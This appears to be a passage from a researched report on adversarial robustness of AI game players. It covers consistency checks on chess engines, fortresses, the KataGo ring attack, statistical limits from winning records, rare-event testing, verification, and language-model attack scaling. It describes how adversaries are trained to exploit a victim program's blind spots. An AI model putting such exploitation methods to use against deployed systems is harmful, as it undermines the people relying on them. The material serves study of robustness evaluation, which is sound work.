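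### Equivalent positions with different evaluations

Researchers can detect an engine's mistakes without knowing the correct answers by giving it two positions that must have the same value. If its evaluations differ, at least one of them is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr ran four such checks on Leela with 400 visits per move, which is enough for superhuman play.

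One check swaps the two sides' pieces and the turn to move. Another rotates or reflects a board without pawns or castling rights, where direction doesn't matter. The other two compare Leela's evaluation before and after a move. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value of the position, and playing Leela's recommended move should hardly change the evaluation.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), so a difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win.

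| Check | Positions | Difference above 0.25 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

The rotation check needs positions without pawns, which are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated its boards at random. They took the positions for the other three checks from master games. In one of these positions, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

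More search made Leela more consistent, but the improvement slowed. In the recommended-move check, the share of positions with a difference above 0.25 fell from 11.2% with one visit to 0.2% with 400 visits and 0.03% with 3,200.

Fluri and colleagues also found failures more often when they replaced random sampling with a directed search. Their evolutionary algorithm starts with 1,000 random boards, keeps those on which Leela is most inconsistent, and alters them by moving or exchanging pieces. With Leela at 1,600 visits, between 0.08% and 0.2% of the boards from this search showed a difference above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random boards. A low failure rate in a random sample therefore doesn't rule out failures that a directed search finds fairly often.

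Stockfish fails the same kinds of check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions using metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that checks whether related inputs produce properly related outputs. Stockfish deviated noticeably from every relation they tested, including those based on reflecting the board and swapping the two sides.

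The study let Stockfish look only 10 plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player, and its test positions included random ones and checkmate problems. A replication, *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), confirmed the inconsistencies under these conditions but questioned how much they mattered. Stockfish was much more consistent with positions from real games and deeper searches, and for each position the replication found a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. Most of the original failures therefore reflect the shallow search rather than a lasting weakness in normal play.

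### Fortresses and Penrose's puzzle

Deeper search is less effective against a fortress, a defensive setup that holds a draw because the stronger side cannot break in. People can often recognize one at a glance. An engine's evaluation favors the side with far more material, and the engine can shuffle pieces for a long time without reaching a position that contradicts this evaluation. Under the fifty-move rule, the game is drawn after 100 plies without a capture or pawn move, but that is usually too far ahead for a search to reach.

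The physicist Roger Penrose publicised a puzzle of this kind to illustrate how human thinking differs from a computer's. White is far behind in material but can draw by keeping the king on white squares. Zahavy and colleagues built a set of 53 positions from this puzzle, another by Penrose, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. They counted a position as solved if the program's evaluation after searching was close to the true result.

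They also tested programs on Hard Talkchess, a set of 200 positions that computer-chess enthusiasts had found difficult for engines. In the shorter search, Stockfish had 2 minutes per position and AlphaZero had 1 million simulations (its equivalent of visits). In the longer search, Stockfish had 20 minutes and AlphaZero had 100 million simulations.

| Program | Penrose set, shorter search | Penrose set, longer search | Hard Talkchess, shorter search | Hard Talkchess, longer search |
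|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% | 57% | 74% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% | 80% | 88% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% | 32% | 66% |

*Share of positions solved.*

The longer search removed between 39% and 50% of each program's failures on Hard Talkchess, but only between 3% and 25% on the Penrose set.

Zahavy and colleagues hoped that a varied team of players would do better than a single one. They trained ten versions of AlphaZero within one network and rewarded most of them for placing their pieces differently from the others. The team solved only 55% of the Penrose set with the longer search, even when a position counted as solved if any of the ten got it right.

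Training on the positions worked much better. A version of AlphaZero that used less compute had solved under 4% of the Penrose set, but it solved 96% after half its training games started from the puzzles, without being given the solutions. When Zahavy and colleagues trained it on 36 randomly chosen positions, it solved 15 of the other 17, most of which were close variants of positions it had trained on. When they instead held out Penrose's original puzzle and all its variations, 17 positions in total, it solved only 2.

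As with the repairs to KataGo, a system trained by self-play can learn to handle a rare kind of position once someone supplies examples, but what it learns may not generalize far beyond them.

### From a misjudged position to a won game

An opponent can exploit a wrong evaluation only if, among other conditions, they can reach the position from the start of the game while the engine chooses half the moves. As far as anyone knows, Fluri and colleagues' random boards and Penrose's puzzle don't meet this condition.

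A wrong evaluation can be exploited only if it also leads to a wrong move. In one position from the Penrose set, White has only two legal moves and both draw, so AlphaZero can't choose a wrong move even though its value network predicts a win for White. Hedinn Steingrimsson, a grandmaster who studied Leela's play in fortresses, found that Leela sometimes chose the correct move without evaluating the position correctly. At other times it missed the correct move because it had hardly explored it.

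Finally, the wrong move must change the result in the opponent's favour. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, an opponent can exploit an engine only by getting it to turn a draw into a loss. Mistaking a fortress for a win is usually harmless, because the engine tries to win, fails and draws.

The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes an engine game from April 2025 in which Stockfish evaluated its position as almost certainly won. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. Stockfish had misjudged a position that arose in real play against a strong opponent, but it still went on to win the match.

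The error becomes dangerous if the engine takes risks to avoid the draw. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura exploited this in 2008 against Rybka, then the top engine. Zahavy and colleagues recount that he blocked the position, offered sacrifices and got Rybka to press too hard for a win, and Rybka eventually lost. The exploit was complete, but programmers had written Rybka's evaluation by hand, so the game doesn't show that the same plan works against an engine with a trained network. Nakamura later used similar tactics against a bot called Mittens and drew.

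Engine errors have also decided games between people. In the 2004 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik prepared a line that his engine initially rated as winning for him. His opponent, Peter Leko, let his own engine calculate for longer, found that the line led to checkmate against Kramnik, and won the game. Modern engines solve the position easily, but it met all three conditions: it arose in a real game, the wrong evaluation led to a wrong choice, and that choice lost the game.

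The ring attack on KataGo meets these conditions in almost every game, even though the adversary has to create a kind of position that is rare in ordinary Go. The rarity of fortresses in ordinary chess therefore does little by itself to protect an engine. An engine would be protected if opponents could not create fortresses or could not profit from them.

### Draws at the top

Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may consult engines. Leading players now draw the great majority of their games, even in world championship finals. If engines often recommended losing moves in normal openings, opponents with this much time should win more often.

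Correspondence games don't test whether an adversary could beat one fixed engine. A correspondence player can compare several engines, overrule them and let them search for days, and so may avoid a mistake that one engine would make after a few minutes of search. If both players trust the same wrong evaluation, neither will try to exploit it. Like the professionals who practised with KataGo, they also have little reason to try a long series of moves that every engine rates as bad.

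Chess engines often draw against each other. AlphaZero drew 72 of its 100 games against Stockfish in 2017 and won the rest. To reduce draws, the Top Chess Engine Championship now starts games from openings that favour one side and has each engine play both sides. Zahavy and colleagues similarly used 74 openings chosen by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler. When the strongest program in their team played AlphaZero from these positions, with 400 simulations a move, the two drew only about 3% of the games.

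These matches also gave some indication of how much a player can gain by adapting to AlphaZero. The strongest team member scored 54.3%. When Zahavy and colleagues instead chose a player for each opening, using the team's results from other games against AlphaZero, the score rose to 57.2%. This gain is small compared with the results against KataGo, but every team member had trained to play good chess rather than only to beat AlphaZero.

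Even a large head start hasn't helped humans find a weakness they can exploit in the chess engine Leela. In 2025, a version of Leela tuned to play without one of its knights beat Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in online blitz games. No known attack on Leela is equivalent to the ring attack in Go, which let Kellin Pelrine beat a version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

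### Why chess might differ from Go

Draws leave room for error in chess. A player can slip from equality into a slightly worse position and still draw. Go with a half-point komi has no draws, so any mistake that loses the lead also loses the game. The high share of draws between strong chess engines fits this explanation. Draws also give an adversary less to learn from. Against an opponent that moved at random, Timbers and colleagues' method soon won almost every game of Go but drew about 10% of its chess games.

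In a sample of the ring adversary's wins over KataGo, the smallest margin was 47.5 points, so KataGo would have lost those games even if Go counted any result within 40 points as a draw. A chess error of that size would lose too. Draws can explain why small mistakes don't lose chess games, but not why nobody has found a large one. A direct test would train an adversary against Leela from openings where one side can barely draw, with each player taking both sides. No published experiment appears to have done this.

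Search finds captures sooner in chess than in Go. An adversary using the ring attack in Go can delay the capture, whereas serious threats in chess more often win material or force checkmate within a few moves. The consistency checks and the results on Hard Talkchess support part of this explanation, since many chess errors disappear with more search.

Fortresses are an exception, because the engine must recognise that the stronger side can never make progress. But they mostly lead an engine to expect a win in a drawn position, which does no harm unless it takes too many risks trying to win. Search plausibly removes most of the errors that would lose a game and leaves more of those that wouldn't. Nobody has tested this by measuring how deep an engine must search to detect traps set by an adversary trained against it.

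Fast search makes up for small networks. Fluri and colleagues found that Stockfish needed to examine about 81,000 positions per move to match Leela examining 400. With its older handwritten evaluation, Stockfish needed about 4.1 million. Examining so many positions might correct errors that a slower engine would leave uncorrected.

Fluri and colleagues have partly tested this idea. At equal playing strength, Stockfish was more consistent on most of the checks with its handwritten evaluation than with its neural network. When they cut the handwritten version's search to 81,000 positions a move, its advantage disappeared, and it did much worse than the network version on rotated and reflected boards. They treat this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

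Stockfish had more large inconsistencies than Leela on most checks, so the results don't show that it is more robust. Part of the gap, though, comes from how Stockfish converts its scores into chances of winning. Differences in search speed and network size also can't explain why no exploit is known against Leela, which combines slow search with a large network much as KataGo does.

**Chess may have fewer cycles.** Zahavy and colleagues suggest that chess is transitive, meaning it has no such cycles. They tried several methods of choosing training opponents, including some designed for non-transitive games, and the more elaborate ones brought no clear benefit. This is only indirect evidence, since comparing players trained to play well would not have revealed the ring adversary in Go either.

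Nobody has published an adversary that beats Leela, but perhaps nobody has tried hard enough. The published chess attack used no curriculum and targeted a much weaker victim than Leela, so it is unclear whether it failed because chess differs from Go or because less effort went into it. Researchers could adapt the training procedure that beat KataGo to Leela, starting with early networks and little search. Until someone reports such an attempt, the lack of a published winning adversary doesn't show that one would be hard to train.

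## How much confidence a winning record justifies

Leela's record today looks much like KataGo's did in early 2022, when KataGo had played publicly for about three years with no known exploit. How much confidence such a record justifies depends on how many games it covers and who the opponents were.

### What a run of wins shows

Suppose that a program has won 1,000 independent games without a loss. If its true chance of losing a game is $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.3%. For any large number of games $n$, the same calculation gives a 95% upper limit on the loss rate:

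$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons whose patients have not yet suffered a particular complication.

A short record gives only a loose limit. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and Wang and colleagues used this result as the starting point for one of their estimates of KataGo's strength. They acknowledge that it supports a win rate of only about 83% with 95% confidence. (Their figure comes from a two-sided interval. The one-sided calculation above gives 86%.)

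Twenty games against four people also provide less information than single games against 20 people. If each professional either has a method that beats ELF or doesn't, the sample size is effectively four. Even if 53% of similar players had such a method, a sample of four would include none of them about 5% of the time.

The limit also applies only to opponents drawn in the same way as those in the record. Let $q_i$ be the share of games played against opponent $i$, and $\ell_i$ the chance that this opponent wins. The program's overall loss rate is

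$$L = \sum_i q_i\,\ell_i.$$

A thousand straight wins limit the program's average loss rate $L$ to about 0.3%. Exploitability depends on the largest loss rate $\ell_i$ against any possible opponent, including those the program has never played, for which $q_i = 0$. Opponents who win 97% of their games against it could make up 0.3% of the population without making the record surprising. The record therefore limits how common such opponents are, but not how often one of them would win.

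For KataGo, these shares changed once people learned the ring attack. The program's overall loss rate could rise without any change to its network.

The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 56.6 million games of self-play. If a strategy had never come up in those games, the rule of three would put its frequency in further self-play at no more than about one game in 19 million, but an opponent who used it deliberately could still win almost every time.

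Public play was a somewhat better test than games against random strangers. Wang and colleagues point out that people on the KGS server can play a bot repeatedly and adjust their strategy while the bot stays the same. Players can also study KataGo's code and weights. In a sense, KataGo's users had been attacking it for years, but they had little reason to try plans that KataGo rated as terrible.

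The rule of three leaves out everything known before the first game. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has never occurred, an analyst should combine the record with all other available information. Starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 1,000 wins, treating every loss rate as equally likely beforehand gives an expected loss rate of 0.10%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.05%.

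In 2022, there was more reason to suspect a weakness in KataGo than its playing record alone suggested. KataGo had struggled with ladders in the past, for example, and simulated robots had fallen over when an opponent lay on the ground. People drew very different conclusions. Adam Gleave, who managed the project that looked for weaknesses in KataGo, has recalled that about half of those who gave him an opinion thought he was extremely unlikely to find a serious one. The other half thought that such weaknesses obviously existed and weren't worth demonstrating.

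### Finding failures that random testing misses

Ordinary testing is especially inefficient when failures are rare and serious. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a company for which one car crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles.

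Uesato and colleagues studied two learned systems in simulation. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid robot and failed if the robot fell. A typical humanoid controller failed once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting poses at random would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more episodes than the controller was trained on.

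To find failures faster, the researchers trained a second network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. The finished controller failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor learned from earlier versions, which failed more often. For each test of the humanoid, the method drew 10,000 starting poses at random and ran only the one the predictor rated most dangerous.

This reduced the typical number of episodes needed to find a failure from 1,000 to 5 for driving, and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. After 70 minutes of training the predictor, finding a humanoid failure took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours.

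Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none in one humanoid controller that still had weaknesses, because the controller had learned to handle those starts. After its repairs, KataGo could similarly stop known attacks but was still vulnerable to new ones.

A test that deliberately selects dangerous conditions will overstate how often failures occur in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

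$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if test $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, $p(x_t)$ is how often its starting condition occurs normally, and $q(x_t)$ is how often testing selects it. If testing selects sharp bends 50 times as often as they normally occur, each crash on one counts as a fiftieth of a crash. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

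The method relies on earlier versions failing in related ways, which was only partly true of KataGo. The adversary that beat the 2022 network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one.

More recent work applies these ideas to language models, whose developers can test only a tiny fraction of the requests that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then use the highest probabilities to forecast the risk from a larger number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

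*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen many times. It also warns that importance sampling can break down if the test rarely tries some of the ways a failure occurs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample partial responses from the original model and periodically shift effort towards those that seem more likely to end in failure, which avoids training a separate model to select the tests.

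All these methods estimate how often something goes wrong under stated conditions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. In Go, finding the failure can matter more, because an opponent may be able to produce a one-in-a-billion position in every game.

### What a failed attack adds

A program's record is more reassuring if some of its opponents were trained specifically to beat it. Even then, a failed attack is evidence only that the program can withstand the method the attackers used, with the access they had and the computation they spent.

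Gleave has recalled that after Wang and colleagues patched KataGo's habit of passing while behind, they doubted that their method could beat the stronger program and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary's win rate began to climb. If they had cancelled it, KataGo would have had a record of resisting a substantial attack.

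Tseng and colleagues define three kinds of robustness that make such claims more precise. The first, human robustness, means that nobody can make the program commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. In the formal definition, an all-knowing observer chooses when a person takes over from the program. The program fails if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, would then consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

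The person doesn't have to play better than the program overall or know when an attack is coming. The word "intentionally" excludes beginners who save a group by accident because they like capturing stones that are already dead. The definition also requires a stated set of opponents. Without one, no program could pass, because one can imagine an overwhelmingly strong opponent that resigns whenever it detects human help.

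None of the Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested met even the weakest version of this standard, because an amateur could stop the attacks on them almost every time.

A program's training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move. A successful attack gives an upper limit on this amount. For example, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary with 4.7% as much computation as was used to train KataGo, and it won 64.6% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The least training computation needed to win half the games was therefore at most 4.7% of KataGo's.

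A failed attack gives no corresponding lower limit on the resources needed, because another method might succeed with fewer. The resources needed also depend on the attacker's access to the program. Someone with a copy of its weights can win half the games without any training by having the copy play the original.

Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues suggest comparing this improvement with the program's improvement against a fixed version of itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that increasing an early KataGo network's search 50-fold, from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, would add about 834 Elo points in ordinary play. Against the ring adversary, increasing the search about 2,400-fold raised KataGo's win rate from 2.7% to 28%, a gain of only about 460 points by the Elo formula. The comparison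 is rough because the 28% comes from 50 games and the 834 points are an extrapolation, but the difference is large.

A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. The gift adversary, for instance, stops working when KataGo searches enough, but it took fairly little compute to train and causes mistakes that amateurs would avoid.

A developer whose attacks have failed could report the results like this (the numbers are made up):

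We trained five adversaries against the program, each from different starting weights and with 10% of the program's training computation. They had access to the program's network output but not its weights. The same method beat an older version with a known flaw. At 4,096 visits a move, the program won all 1,000 test games against the strongest adversary. It lost 1% of its games to that adversary at 512 visits and 12% at 64 visits. A strong amateur reviewed those losses and found no mistake that an ordinary club player would have avoided.

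The rule of three works well for the 1,000 wins if the adversary and the program stay fixed and their games vary independently. The program's loss rate against this adversary at 4,096 visits is then probably below 0.3%. The report gives no such limit for a sixth adversary. The report could also become outdated if someone published an adversary that was a better starting point.

### Why formal proof hasn't settled the question

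Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input of a given kind. With neural networks, researchers often try to prove that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter its label. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even such properties is NP-complete for networks built from a common type of unit, so no known algorithm can check them efficiently in every case. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked performs about 33 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate one position.

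Verifying a Go program is hard for reasons besides size. Slightly altering a few pixels shouldn't change an image classifier's answer from cat to dog, but moving one Go stone can change who is actually winning. Uesato and colleagues note that many researchers have questioned the practical value of guarantees about small changes, even for images. Researchers have struggled to extend these guarantees to larger changes because people must then judge the correct labels. In Go, the rules determine the winner of a finished game, but nobody knows the correct result of most unfinished positions, so a verifier can't simply check that the program never turns a winning position into a losing one.

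A proof could instead show that the program wins whole games with one colour whatever its opponent does. It would have to account for every legal reply and for the program's search, not just its network. At 4,096 visits a move, the search makes about 600,000 visits over 150 of the program's moves. Only positions reachable through the program's own moves would need checking, but there would still be far too many. Researchers could calculate the worst case for the poker program Cepheus because limit hold'em is a vastly smaller game.

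KataGo can prove that the opponent can never capture certain groups, called pass-alive groups, using an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976. But most groups in an unfinished game of Go, including the rings that adversaries capture, aren't pass-alive.

Proving a narrower property can also leave serious flaws undetected. The patch against early passes worked as intended, but it also forced KataGo to make losing moves in a seki. In one position, this turned an 8.5-point win into a 25.5-point loss.

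### The dispute over "superhuman"

If an amateur can beat a Go program almost every time, calling the program superhuman seems odd. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* treats the ring attack as ordinary preparation. Someone about to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen might study his games with a computer and find a flaw in a favourite opening, and a win that exploited the flaw would still be that person's own.

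The attacker also has to understand the exploit. Nobody can memorise every possible continuation, so a computer can only supply a general idea, which the player must then apply to new positions. Kellin Pelrine, who beat KataGo by hand, was a strong amateur whom the author compares to an international master in chess.

A critic in the discussion objected that training the attack took a significant fraction of the computation used to train KataGo. The critic thought that if someone queried a simulation of Carlsen millions of times and trained a program to exploit it, it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten Carlsen. Another participant suggested that Carlsen might already have an answer to the prepared line. A person can also change strategy after losing, while a program with fixed weights keeps the same weakness.

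Comparing KataGo's record with a human's requires care because nobody can copy a professional, stop the copy from learning and play it a million times. If someone could, people might turn out to have strange weaknesses too. The post's author doubts that a weak player could exploit one of Carlsen's weaknesses, but there is no practical way to check.

Still, KataGo's failure to adapt can't explain why it loses the first time it meets the attack. An amateur who had never seen the attack could save the ring from the same position. The computation used to build the adversary explains how researchers found the weakness, but not why KataGo misses a threat that ordinary players can see.

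The disagreement is partly about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play, but it performs worse than an amateur in certain positions that an opponent can create. This weakness may not matter to a user who wants analysis of normal games, but someone relying on the program to beat a determined opponent needs to know about it.

### From Go to other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues consider Go an unusually favourable setting for robustness. Programs are already far stronger than people, an opponent can make only a limited set of legal moves, and every training game has an opponent trying to win. Developers also had a clear problem to solve, since people could understand the ring attack and explain how to stop it. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this difficult in Go, it will probably be harder in more open-ended applications.

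But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. One misjudged group can decide a Go game, and an opponent has more than 100 moves to create one. Attackers may have fewer chances to interact with other systems, or people may be able to step in when something looks wrong. These systems may also learn from more varied data than games against themselves. The Go results come mainly from programs with closely related training methods, and researchers haven't shown that the same approach beats a top chess engine.

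The attacks are good evidence that excellent average performance doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance. They're weaker evidence about how hard it will be to make other systems robust, because a system that receives more kinds of input also differs from a Go program in other ways. An open-ended system gives attackers more to try, but some of its mistakes may be easier to detect or reverse than the loss of a large group in Go.

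Language models offer one way to test whether more capable systems are also more robust outside games. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, including Tseng and Gleave, tested several attacks on models of different sizes, mainly using classification tasks. Without specific safety training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. They needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but used computation less efficiently in that training. Attackers could keep raising their success rate by using more computation. For all the models studied, extra computation improved attacks faster than defences, although the trends suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with much larger models.
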